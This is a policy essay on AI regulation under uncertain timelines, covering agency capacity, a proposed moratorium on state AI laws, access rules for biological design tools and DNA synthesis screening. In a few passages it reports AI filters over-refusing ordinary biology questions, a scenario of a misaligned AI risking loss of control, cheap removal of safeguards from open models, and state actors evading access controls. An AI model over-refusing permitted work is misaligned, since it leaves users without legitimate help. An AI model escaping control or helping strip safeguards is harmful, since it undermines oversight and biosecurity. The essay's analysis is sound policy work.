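Clark (2025), in *What if the timelines are correct?*, separates "no regret" actions from bets that powerful AI will arrive soon. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts four things in the no-regret group: independent organisations to test models, government monitoring of AI's economic effects, investment in chip factories and electricity, and better security at frontier developers.

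His examples of bets are more drastic. Developers could adopt security so strict that it makes their employees miserable at work. Governments could require outside testing before every deployment, or campaigners could publicise particular misuses to alarm policymakers. If powerful AI took much longer to arrive than expected, the security and testing would have slowed progress and might provoke a backlash, while the campaigns could leave people less willing to believe later warnings.

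Security is in both groups, so whether a measure is a bet can depend on how far it goes. People also disagree about which measures are bets. The joint statement in Asterisk lists independent audits, during and at the end of training, among the measures that suit any future. Clark thinks compulsory testing before deployment, a fairly similar measure, would be extremely costly if timelines turned out to be long.

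Clark checks his no-regret actions against powerful AI arriving in 2030, 2035 or 2040, but not against a lasting plateau. If AI stalled, reporting duties and whistleblower protection would cost little, but chip factories and power stations built for demand that never came could waste a great deal of money. Most of Winter and Bullock's measures would waste less, because the main losses would be salaries and budgets. Winter and Bullock claim only that some policies improve safety without slowing innovation, and they acknowledge that the two aims sometimes conflict.

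Abrupt change is a more serious problem. Clark asked whether his no-regret actions would be enough if powerful systems arrived in late 2026 or 2027, and answered "almost certainly not". Winter and Bullock's fourth assumption supports the same conclusion. If institutions take five years to build and transformative AI arrives in two, a government that starts today will still be unprepared.

Winter and Bullock reply that partial preparation is better than none. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, expects the American government to take over the development of advanced AI in a rush, perhaps from 2027 or 2028. They doubt his certainty, but say that even such a takeover would go better if officials already had good information and qualified staff. They also accept that preparation may stop being enough, and that imminent danger could make substantive regulation necessary. Their argument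 is a good reason to adopt the measures they propose whatever one expects of AI, but it doesn't show that the measures would work in time.

Leicht, in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, adds that politics may get worse just when governments most need to decide well. He expects a gap of some years between human-level AI and superintelligence, during which mass unemployment or conflict between states could push legislators towards reckless policies. A shock might persuade them to act, but too late to build the capacity they would need. He would therefore work now on the effects of AI on jobs, fair access between countries and officials' understanding of the technology, rather than on detailed rules for superintelligence. He does not intend this advice for people who expect a rapid intelligence explosion, in which AI systems quickly build better ones, because that would leave no such gap.

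### The fear that new powers will be used

Libertarians have the opposite worry, that an agency with the staff and authority to regulate will find reasons to do so. Winter and Bullock describe this as giving regulators hammers that might lead them to "hallucinate nails". They cannot rule this out, but they argue that deliberately keeping regulators weak is short-sighted and that elected officials should supervise regulators instead. They add that gathering reports, testing models and hiring experts leave little room for abuse.

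Under the loss table's assumptions, a new agency that raised d by ten percentage points would reduce a permissive government's average loss by 1.7. That gain would disappear if the agency also became about 18 points more likely to ban a harmless tool. An opponent of regulation can therefore reject the agency on these grounds only if they think such mistakes are quite likely, although the 18-point threshold would be lower if bans were harder to repeal than the table assumes.

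Bullock (2026) also appeals to companies' interests. If rapid progress alarmed the public and brought demands for regulation, companies might prefer a competent agency that could respond narrowly. Without one, legislators could hurriedly pass a much harsher law.

A government might also use its capacity to entrench itself or punish opponents. Because of this risk, Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers off their list. They cite the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, in which they think the government appears to have abused emergency powers to punish Anthropic for taking lawful positions in a contract negotiation. But the government might need the same powers in a real emergency, for example to keep a dangerous model out of military supply chains. They suggest letting officials use only AI systems that refuse to carry out illegal orders.

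Their reliance on supervision is least convincing for the United States, where they count the White House among the supervisors. White House oversight is no protection against a president who wants to misuse an agency. One reader replied to Bullock that the Supreme Court had ended the Federal Trade Commission's political independence on 29 June 2026, which would make it hard to build an expert staff there. Congress can still limit an agency's powers, but this works best if it does so before anyone wants to exceed them.

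### Testing a policy in a concrete scenario

The AI Futures Project thinks many AI policies sound good only because their supporters have not imagined them in use. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* asks anyone proposing a policy to write a plausible story in which that policy makes the world better. At each step, the writer has to say what happens next and check that companies and governments are still following their incentives.

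The post uses legal liability as an example. In one scenario, an American company has an AI system that speeds up its research fiftyfold but may be misaligned, with aims that differ from its developers'. A Chinese competitor is two months behind. The American company can either continue and risk losing control of the system or stop and give up its lead. A law making developers pay for damage may have prevented some risky products earlier, but it would hardly affect this decision. The post accepts that liability could still help in a misuse scenario, where courts would survive to enforce it.

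Writing scenarios also changed the project's plans. Its researchers wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause, then realised that neither could check whether the other was complying, because much of the technology needed did not exist. They added a crash programme to develop that technology earlier in the story.

The AI Futures Project's finished scenario, *AI 2040*, appeared in July 2026. *AI 2040* presents the scenario as a recommendation, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists the plan's main elements. The two governments would prohibit rapid progress driven by automated AI research, require openness about frontier training, let several companies and countries reach similar capabilities, and arrange to destroy new computing capacity if the deal failed. According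 to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers do not think people can prevent superintelligence altogether, but believe people can slow it down enough to prepare.

The same test shows a gap in radical optionality. Suppose a whistleblower tells a well-staffed agency about the fiftyfold speed-up. Its officials understand the danger much sooner than they would have without the new protections, but they can stop the company only if a law lets them and someone is willing to give the order. Winter and Bullock leave most of those decisions for later. Another of Bullock's readers observed that deciding when to use the capacity to act is a separate and harder task than building it.

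Scenario testing has the opposite weakness, because a scenario follows a single path in detail. The AI Futures Project warns that writers may become overconfident in a story or give it too much weight, and says a good policy must also work in many other plausible worlds. It compares a scenario to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid, which helps the client reject bad proposals but isn't enough by itself to win the contract. A scenario used this way can show that a policy fails even if people disagree about how likely the story is.

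### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor would put more effort into resilience, which means helping society withstand the misuse of AI, and less into nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in few hands. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they argue that nonproliferation is brittle because it "relies on a single chokepoint", whereas resilience spreads defences across society. If three independent defences each fail 30% of the time, all three fail together only 2.7% of the time, compared with 10% for a single control that fails 10% of the time. The advantage shrinks if the same capability can defeat several defences at once.

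Resilience can also make a decision less sensitive to forecasts. Suppose better defences halved the harm from misuse in the loss table. In the dangerous future, the loss would then be 50 under open release and 13.5 under either managed access or a ban. Managed access would be the best choice if the chance of danger was between about 5% and 100%, instead of between 2.6% and 50%. Two legislators who put the danger at 10% and 90% could both vote for the same rule.

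Somebody still has to predict which defences will be effective and pay for them before the danger arrives. According to the essay, governments have been slow to do this because resilience requires them to improve ordinary policymaking, which is difficult when the federal government struggles to adapt, and because officials find it easier to justify imposing rules on AI companies than on society at large.

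In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor also make reducing uncertainty a major goal of policy, and warn that drastic measures based on fear of superintelligence could make things much worse. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* criticises them for dismissing risks they call speculative and for being reluctant to prepare for risks that are not yet immediate. This objection matters most for defences that take a long time to build, because a government that waits until a threat is immediate may have to fall back on the controls that Narayanan and Kapoor dislike.

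### How sure a legislator should be

Dean Ball, who worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, writes in Hyperdimensional's *How I Approach AI Policy* that he needs much more confidence in a prediction to recommend a costly law than to make a personal decision. He suspected that models would soon pose new biological and cyber risks, but he opposed California's SB 1047 because he was unsure of the timing and nature of the threat. He said publicly that he would change his mind if models learned to reflect on their reasoning and correct their mistakes. After studying OpenAI's o1, he decided that they had, and a year later he supported SB 53.

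Ball had in effect set himself a trigger and kept to it, which some companies have not done. He is cautious because early choices in regulation restrict later ones. For now he prefers policies that are useful whatever form transformative AI takes, and he rejects the criticism that such a "no regrets" plan merely avoids hard decisions.

How confident legislators should be of danger before they restrict release depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If a legislator kept open release until danger was at least 50% likely, then at a 20% chance of danger the expected loss in the loss table would be 20, compared with 6.6 under managed access. Ball could answer that the table understates the harm from a bad law that lasts for decades. But one of his readers pointed out that inaction can also lock a country into a damaging path. Ball also predicts that AI politics will become coarser and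 more populist, which may make a sensible law harder to pass later.

The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that waiting would bring enough certainty. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he argues that experts disagree so much about when transformative AI will arrive that everyone should allow for a wide range of dates. His own median estimate is 2038, and he gives an 80% chance that it will arrive between 3 and 100 years after the time he was writing. He thinks the uncertainty will probably last until transformative AI is already arriving, leaving time only for crude responses.

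Even people known for short timelines have broad forecasts. Ord breaks down the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of *AI 2027*, by American presidential term. The chance that transformative AI arrives is 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later still. By this forecast, a government that planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being wrong.

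Ord therefore recommends that governments hedge against transformative AI arriving early, when they would be least prepared, while some people start work that takes longer to pay off, such as founding a research field. He puts the chance of it arriving within five years at about one in five, so a project that needs five years keeps roughly 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He is wary of plans that depend heavily on today's companies and politics. Export controls on chips, for instance, might delay China in the short run but lead it to build a stronger chip industry by 2035.

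Preparing for both early and late arrival of advanced AI still requires some forecasting, because governments need rough probabilities to divide their money between the two. But a government that funds both can be wrong about the date without wasting all its money.

### The proposed moratorium on state AI laws

Congress came close to committing itself in the other direction. A budget bill in June 2025 contained a moratorium that, in its main form, would have stopped American states from enforcing AI regulations for ten years. Its supporters later reduced it to five years, exempted generally applicable laws, and limited it to states that accepted certain federal broadband funds. The Senate then removed it by 99 votes to 1.

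Supporters of the moratorium feared that developers would face inconsistent state rules. The concern is reasonable because companies offer the same models throughout the country, and a developer that cannot make a separate version for each state may have to follow the strictest rules everywhere. A mistake in one state's law could then affect the whole country. Ball's point about path dependence also applies to state laws, so a supporter could argue that the moratorium would have kept options open by letting Congress write a national law before the states had entrenched their own.

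Winter and Bullock agree that uniform federal rules would be better, and they expect Congress to override some state laws eventually. But they consider the harm from differing state laws almost entirely hypothetical so far. State laws on frontier models partly support this view, since New York amended its thresholds to match California's and Illinois adopted the same ones. Other states could still choose different rules.

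Their main objection is that the moratorium would have removed state regulation without replacing it. Congress passes few laws (only 27 in 2023), so it probably would not have reversed or replaced the moratorium soon. A supporter of the moratorium can answer that Congress's slowness also makes bad state laws hard to override. But a state can fix its own law without Congress, as New York did, whereas no state could have lifted a federal moratorium.

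The length of the moratorium was also a bet on when transformative AI would arrive. A ten-year moratorium starting in 2025 would have covered all of 2029 to 2035, when Ball, who is not keen on regulation, guesses that transformative AI will first appear. The five-year version would have been less risky, but Winter and Bullock say it was unclear which state laws would have counted as generally applicable. Under either version, officials might also have lost the safety plans and incident reports that laws such as SB 53 require, which could provide evidence for a federal law.

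Winter and Bullock recommend replacing state laws one subject at a time. Congress could set federal transparency duties and override the states' versions in the same bill. If it decided that nobody should regulate some activity, it could say so, as it did for airlines in 1978. Developers would get uniform rules more slowly than under a moratorium, but states could keep acting on subjects Congress had not yet reached.

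## Biological design tools: how permissive to be

Expert staff and reporting requirements would help a government judge biological design tools, but someone still has to decide who may use them. The evidence for that decision has improved since 2025, although much of it is about chatbots rather than the tools.

### What the tools are and who builds them

A biological design tool usually returns a sequence, a structure or a score, rather than the text a chatbot gives. A vaccine researcher might use one tool to propose variants of a protein and another to predict which of them will be stable, then make the most promising few in a laboratory. Many advanced tools are hard for outsiders to operate. Users often have to prepare the inputs correctly, write their own code and interpret technical results, according to *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model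 Forum, an industry body for large AI developers.

The safeguards that developers build into chatbots suit biological design tools poorly. A chatbot can refuse a request based on what the user writes, but a tool that turns one sequence into another receives no explanation of the user's purpose. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) makes this point about existing AI governance, which mostly assumes language models with content filters and refusals.

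Zakaria was presenting an index by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, whose researchers found 1,131 tools from 76 countries. They assessed 57 leading tools for potential misuse, according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, and rated 13 red (high concern) and 15 amber (should be followed up case by case). Over 60% of the red tools are open source.

Much of the newest work comes from universities. CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society that catalogues research, counted 88 documents on designing genetic sequences, of which 74 were journal articles and eight were patents. Academics also have career reasons to publish what they build. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a post by a University of Virginia academic, explains that promotion committees now reward open code and open weights, after years of persuasion. Many tools need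 only modest computing power and public data. A law restricting them would therefore have to cover many small groups, often abroad, instead of a few companies with supercomputers.

### What the tools can do

*The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report by an expert committee of the US National Academies, sorts possible misuses by how complex the biology is.

| Task | What tools could do in 2025 | Possible scale of harm |
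|---|---|---|
| Design a single molecule, such as a toxin | Existing tools could do it | Probably local |
| Make an existing pathogen more harmful | Tools could model some specific features, but lacked data and could not capture the full biology | Epidemic or pandemic |
| Design a new virus from scratch | No tool could do it, and the committee knew of no suitable training data | Epidemic or pandemic |

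The committee added that AI does not necessarily make it easier to produce a design physically, which remains a major obstacle.

The last row soon needed qualifying. In September 2025, five months after the assessment, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford released a preprint on viruses whose whole genomes an AI model had written. The final version is *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, by King, Driscoll and colleagues. Bacteriophages are viruses that infect only bacteria. According to the New York Times (2026), the team further trained the institute's Evo model on one well-studied bacteriophage and about 15,000 of its relatives. Evo generated about 700,000 candidate genomes. The team made 285 of them, and 16 (5.6%) produced working viruses, some of which multiplied faster than the natural one.

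This is an advance, but a narrower one than "AI designs viruses" suggests. The protein chemist Oliver Crook told the newspaper that the new viruses were very similar to natural species. According to a review of the preprint on PREreview, the team had not compared Evo with simpler methods, which makes it hard to tell how much the model contributed. The template was also unusually favourable, since it has only 11 genes and scientists have studied it for almost a century. The developers had excluded viruses that infect humans, and similar viruses of animals, plants and fungi, from Evo's training data. Nobody yet knows whether the method would work as well for other groups of viruses.

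### What chatbots add

The laboratory trial of novices, whose results surprised forecasters, is the best evidence on whether AI can replace practical skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They attempted five tasks that model the making of a virus, using a harmless one, and had to work out the methods for themselves. The participants with chatbots could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

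Only nine people completed all three core tasks, and the success rate was no higher with chatbots (5.2%) than with only the internet (6.6%). On growing cells, the easiest core task, 68.8% of the chatbot group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet-only group, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Chatbots therefore probably helped novices somewhat, but probably did not triple their chance of success.

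So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed an important effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without chatbots and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised success from 6.6% to about 12%. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so the people who finished did not show that a novice could do the whole job alone.

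Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, which suggests that novices mainly lacked skills that are easier to learn by watching. But SecureBio and RAND later read the participants' conversations and found that the chatbots often gave wrong advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. Newer models can avoid those mistakes, though they may do little to improve novices' manual skills.

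The results look very different for computer-based work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. People also run biological design tools on computers, so this study may be a better guide than the laboratory trial to whether chatbots will help beginners use those tools. A beginner who obtained a design that way would still have to physically make it.

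AI agents can also run the tools themselves. The Frontier Model Forum's brief describes two dangers. Agents could reduce the skill needed to use existing tools by choosing a tool, preparing its inputs and interpreting its results. They could also increase the maximum possible harm by helping experts combine several tools to produce designs that would otherwise be impractical. The brief cites a RAND evaluation from June 2026 in which agents could already select and operate several biological tools at a basic level. The brief's other claims are mostly expert judgements about what may happen, which the Forum calls preliminary in the title.

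### Four forecasts behind the decision

Whether to restrict the tools depends first on whether AI design will extend from single molecules and bacteriophages to viruses that could cause a pandemic. If it does not, open release will probably do little large-scale harm. The committee doubted that it will, because a virus's ability to spread and cause disease depends on many interacting features of the virus and its host, and scientists have few good data on them. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found no distinct step up in the biological ability of this new general-purpose model, only mixed changes from earlier models, which were already highly capable. However, that test provides little evidence about specialised tools.

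The next forecast is whether computing power or data limits the tools. If computing power does, a cutoff like the 10²³ operations in the revoked American order would cover the dangerous ones. If data does, legislators should pay more attention to who produces and publishes it. The evidence so far suggests that data is the limit. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) cites two models, ESM3 and Evo 2, that did worse on tasks involving viruses after their developers withheld viral data. But future models might learn enough from sequences that are already public, as some models that predict how well a virus will grow have done.

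Legislators also have to guess whether agents will remove the need for skill. The answer, together with the first forecast, determines who the likely attackers are. If design advances but still takes expertise, the danger comes from a few capable teams, including state teams. If agents make existing abilities easy to use but design does not advance, many more people could attempt an attack, though probably on a smaller scale. An amateur would need both kinds of progress to start a pandemic, and some way around the laboratory work. Some experts quoted by Bettelheim and Owens would avoid part of this risk by favouring systems built for one research purpose, such as AlphaFold, over agents that plan and act on their own.

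The size of the benefits is just as uncertain. The National Academies expect the tools to speed up the development of vaccines and treatments, including in an emergency, and to help health agencies detect outbreaks. Governments are already paying for such uses. Hindustan Times reports that the United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. A legislator who restricts the tools has to estimate how much of this work the restriction would slow. That estimate may be no more reliable than an estimate of the danger, because most of the discoveries have not happened yet.

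### Open release

Open release is right if the tools stay research aids, or if other defences would stop a dangerous design from causing an outbreak. It does not restrict research, and any laboratory can adapt a published model to a rare disease or run it without sending confidential data to a company.

Releasing a model openly also leaves the developer with no way to enforce safeguards afterwards. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra reports that her team found it cheap and fairly trivial to remove the safeguards from the open general-purpose models it tested. She adds that getting information from a model is only one small step towards an attack.

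Withholding dangerous data from training, as Evo's developers did, gives stronger protection than a refusal because the model never learns the ability, but the protection is not permanent. Bloomfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers further trained the published Evo 2 on the kind of viruses its developers had left out, which improved its predictions about them. A developer who publishes such a model is relying on other people lacking either the missing data or the skill to use them.

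The decision whether to publish a tool matters most when the tool is more capable than anything already public. Refusing to publish one that only matches a free tool would slow research and protect almost nobody. Most of the index's red tools are already open, so legislators can now control access only to the next generation, and only if they or the developers can recognise a more dangerous tool before its release.

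### Assessment before release

Under this option, developers or independent testers would examine each tool before publication and hold back only the ones that seem dangerous. This is the right choice if tools will differ widely in how dangerous they are and tests can tell them apart with error rates as low as those required in the earlier loss table.

No test of biological design tools has a known error rate. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, finds that developers have no standard thresholds for dangerous capabilities. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that biological evaluations are hard to compare even for general-purpose models, which face binding European rules, because developers use different methods and baselines. "What is the risk of what I've never seen before?" Moritz Hanke of the Johns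 Hopkins Center for Health Security asked in an interview with The New York Times, adding that scientists do not agree on how to judge a virus made by AI.

American research policy hardly covers this work. In July 2026 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, issued a policy against experiments that make biological agents more harmful. The policy leaves out computer-based research unless it involves an agent already known to be of concern.

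Assessment would delay research somewhat, especially for small groups without a biosecurity expert. A government could limit the burden by quickly sorting the tools first. In the RAND Europe index, 29 of the 57 leading tools needed no immediate action, and most of the 1,131 tools never reached the detailed assessment. RAND plans to update the index continuously and to offer developers a calculator for rating their own tools, though the ratings would not certify safety. Unlike a testing requirement, which legislators could repeal at any time, a tool that had wrongly passed could not be recalled.

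The National Academies recommend starting to monitor earlier, with an "if-then" strategy that they say avoids being "prescriptive or restrictive based on predicting future capabilities". Officials would track new datasets as well as new models, because a tool can't learn what isn't in any data. If researchers established clear links between viral sequences and disease severity, for example, officials would test whether AI models could now predict severity. If a model crossed a set threshold, they would assess the risk and act to reduce it.

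This is a good use of the little that people can predict, since data usually come before the ability. But officials still need to know which data lead to which abilities, and how soon. The triggers also need more precise wording. In one of the committee's examples, officials should assess the risk of weapons once a model could "predictably generate" a new virus able to replicate. People could disagree about whether the bacteriophage work met that condition, because only 16 of 285 genomes worked and all resembled natural ones. An unnecessary assessment would have done little harm, but if the response had been a ban on publication, people would have argued at length over the word "predictably".

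Another problem with the strategy is that publishing a dataset can't be undone. Once scientists openly publish a sensitive dataset, anyone can train a model on it. Officials who respond by watching for new models may get an early warning, but too late to restrict access to the data, which is one of the best ways to act on that warning.

### Managed access

Managed access suits the broad middle range of forecasts, in which the tools may become dangerous but most users are harmless. Carter proposes a detailed version for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* describes the framework as having four levels of risk. A tool that predicts how proteins interact might fall in the lowest level, where users face no checks. A model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and tested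 against laboratory results would fall in the highest, where users would need to document their project and have their institution oversee it.

The checks also depend on the kind of access. A developer that keeps the weights and lets people use the model online can watch for misuse and keep safeguards in place, so more people can safely use a risky tool than if each received a copy. But some research requires changing the model itself, which online access may not allow.

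OpenAI already sells access to one model in this way. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that GPT-Rosalind-6, released in October 2026, has the same weights as the company's main model, GPT-6 Astra, but answers more sensitive questions. It refused 9.4% of questions on a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, while GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2%. OpenAI provides it only to organisations that show a legitimate purpose in the life sciences, a credible use and proper control over who can log in. Government bodies can apply separately for defensive work. GPT-Rosalind-6 is a general-purpose model, but a university with enough money could host a biological design tool under similar conditions.

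Money is a serious obstacle to managed access, because a laboratory that manages access has to run servers and check applicants for years, while one that publishes weights has no further work to do. Carter therefore asks funders to offer free or cheap computing to developers who follow the framework. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* says this is probably not enough, since promotion committees would probably still give more credit for an open tool. Managed access also raises a problem of fairness, because a scientist at a famous university can prove a legitimate purpose more easily than one at a small institute in a poor country, who may have a greater need to study a local disease.

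Vetting also works poorly against some of the most capable attackers. Bettelheim and Owens report that between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic disrupted five cases of people using its models in ways that could support biological weapons. The company concluded that state actors of concern "routinely evade our access controls". Identity checks should work better against an amateur or a terrorist with no institution behind them. If the main danger comes from expert teams, managed access will achieve less than its supporters hope.

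AI agents may also weaken access restrictions. The Frontier Model Forum warns that agents may increasingly be able to reproduce parts of a restricted tool from published papers and open software. If this becomes easy, restricting the original tool will mostly inconvenience people who follow the rules. Regulators should also test the version that vetted users receive, because it refuses the fewest requests. GovAI finds that developers' biological evaluations have covered programmes for vetted users less consistently than ordinary releases.

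A developer can loosen managed access at any time. It can usually tighten access again if it has kept the weights to itself, but not once approved users have their own copies or someone has stolen the model.

### Limits on sensitive pathogen data

The remaining option leaves most tools alone and restricts some of the data they learn from. A policy article in *Science* proposed this in February 2026, and Bloomfield and colleagues set out the details in their companion paper. They sort pathogen data into five levels. The vast majority of biological data falls in the lowest level and would have no restrictions. Controls would increase with the data's expected contribution to dangerous abilities, adding records of who downloads the data, then proof of identity, then approval of each use. For the top two levels, researchers would work inside a secure computing system and take out only results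 that someone had checked.

An independent board of experts would write the rules, which would apply to private companies as well as publicly funded scientists. Researchers would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal. The deadline and right to appeal are partly a response to problems at NIH, whose committees for genetic data can take months and offer little or no appeal. Policymakers would also lift limits on data about any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, when fast sharing can save many lives.

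Data limits are the right choice if dangerous abilities depend on data that nobody has yet produced. The proposal covers only new data, since the old data are already public. The limits will achieve little if models can learn what they need from existing sequences, and the authors say they would then have to revise their levels. They also work only if other countries with large laboratories adopt similar rules, because scientists anywhere could publish the same kind of data.

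The National Academies' chapter on data argues against limiting broad categories of data. It holds that nobody can identify in advance which data points would let a model make a dangerous prediction, so regulators would have to exclude large amounts of data, including useful data, which would hinder research and make models worse. The committee prefers that the government build high-quality public datasets, because tools such as AlphaFold have depended on them.

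Bloomfield and colleagues answer part of this objection, because they would let approved scientists use the data instead of excluding it from all training. They do not fully answer the rest, and they describe their levels as hypotheses for others to test. A model trained on the most sensitive data would have to stay inside the secure system, so its developers could not publish it. The NIH's All of Us programme, which holds health data on American volunteers, already has such a rule, and the National Academies note that the rule limits the programme's use for developing AI.

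The proposal may still hinder research less than critics fear. In *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, Judd (2026) complains that American biological data sit in separate collections that do not work together, and proposes managed access as a remedy. With controls in place, some institutions might share data they would otherwise keep to themselves. Bloomfield and colleagues add that limits on data could make open models safer to publish, because people would find it harder to restore abilities that developers had left out. This is probably what would most attract scientists who value openness, since the proposal would restrict a small amount of new data in return for fewer restrictions on tools.

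Legislators can lift limits on data, but like model weights, data cannot be recalled after open publication.

### Whether the asymmetry justifies caution

Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the *Science* proposal, sees the poor record of forecasting as a reason for precaution. Newsmax quotes her as telling Axios that "we don't do a good job of predicting AI capability trends", and that people should try to prevent the worst outcomes even if they are unsure when those might happen. Scientists who favour openness can reply that nobody can predict the medical benefits either, and that a withheld tool might have led to the vaccine for the next pandemic.

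Unpredictability alone therefore supports neither side. Pannu's argument also depends on the claim that a mistaken restriction is easier to correct than a mistaken release. A government can lift a restriction but can't recall a published model. However, patients may die while a restriction delays their treatment, so both mistakes can do permanent harm. The harm from a restriction builds up gradually and stops growing when the government lifts it, whereas the harm from a release may come all at once, and the government can't stop it by withdrawing the tool.

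Delay can do enough harm to outweigh this advantage. Suppose a restriction delays by one year a medicine that would save 10,000 lives annually. To offset those deaths, it would have to reduce the chance of an epidemic that kills a million people by one percentage point. Experts in the epidemic study put the annual chance of one that kills more than 100,000 at only 0.3% without further AI progress. On that estimate, a broad restriction that slowed many medicines would be hard to justify. A restriction that affected only a few tools and delayed no medicine by more than a few weeks would be much easier to defend.

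The advantage also shrinks if governments keep restrictions they no longer need. In the loss table, managed access causes a loss of 2 if the tools stay harmless. Suppose that figure assumes governments lift the rule after two years, so each year adds 1 to the loss. The next table shows how likely danger must be for managed access to beat open release if the rule lasts longer and the other losses stay the same.

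| Years that an unnecessary rule lasts | Loss if tools stay harmless | Chance of danger above which managed access is better |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.6% |
| 5 | 5 | 6.3% |
| 10 | 10 | 11.8% |
| 20 | 20 | 21.1% |

A legislator who puts the chance of danger at 5% should support the rule if it will last two years and oppose it if it will last ten. Two legislators who agree about the biology could therefore vote differently because only one of them trusts officials to end the rule.

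Companies have recently loosened their own restrictions quite fast. According to the Hindustan Times, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with filters that blocked many ordinary biology questions, and an update in August 2026 cut those mistaken blocks by about 85%. Another change in early November raised the share of harmless biology questions that one Anthropic model answered from about 37% to 57%, according to SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), though that still left more than two in five unanswered. Anthropic also risked losing customers. A government agency has less reason to loosen its rules, because it loses little by keeping an outdated one and people will blame it if it lifts the rule just before a disaster.

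Legislators can make the asymmetry more reliable by writing an end date into the restriction. They could require managed access for any new tool that would rate red, and let the rule lapse after two years unless they renewed it. Developers would keep the weights until then, so the government could still choose any of the four options. Most tools would remain open, and the government would learn whether design was moving beyond bacteriophages, whether agents could run the tools for beginners, and how much the rule had slowed research.

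With an expiry clause, a deadlocked legislature may let a necessary rule lapse. That risk is more serious here because developers could then publish their tools, which can't be undone. For the few most dangerous tools, legislators might reasonably have the restriction continue by default until a review finds that other defences are good enough, though this would require a higher estimate of danger. By the table's figures, a restriction expected to last 20 years would be justified only if the chance of danger were above about 21%, eight times the threshold for a two-year rule.

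## Biosecurity measures that do not target the AI tools

To cause an outbreak from a virus design, an attacker would have to obtain genetic material, make the virus in a laboratory and release it, and the virus would then have to spread faster than people could respond. Governments can act at each of these stages without restricting AI tools or their training data. For instance, a check on DNA orders applies equally to a design from an AI model and one copied from a journal, so a legislator might hope to avoid predicting what AI will do.

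Biosecurity measures that do not target AI tools can partly avoid depending on forecasts of AI capabilities. Monitoring for disease is useful whether or not AI becomes dangerous. Measures to block an attack depend more on how AI develops, because they rely on attackers needing certain materials and suppliers recognising dangerous orders.

### How synthesis screening works

Researchers often order DNA online by sending a sequence as text to a company, which makes the molecule and posts it. In synthesis screening, the company checks the order and the customer before making the DNA. Gammack explains the process from inside the industry in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Software compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the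 order.

Private companies took the first steps towards screening after researchers chemically synthesised poliovirus in 2002. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes the American system as a series of reactive steps by companies and the federal government. Many suppliers now follow a common protocol, but Gammack calls it largely an honour system. Screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally loses a sale, so a supplier that skips it can take business from one that screens.

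This explains why many DNA manufacturers want the government to regulate them. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), some of their leaders joined the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI in signing an open letter in June 2026 that asked for a legal duty to screen.

A few careless suppliers can undo much of the others' work. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) lists the 2030 targets of Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds work on screening. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers, and 90% to correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90% applied only to suppliers that screen, suppliers would catch about 72% of dangerous orders placed at random. An attacker would not choose a supplier at random, so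 Sentinel Bio also wants to keep outsiders from learning which suppliers might let an order through.

### The American rules of November 2026

The present rules grew out of the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issued under President Biden's executive order on AI. According to a government page, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, recipients of federal life sciences funding could buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the bench-top machines that make them, only from suppliers that followed the framework. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework.

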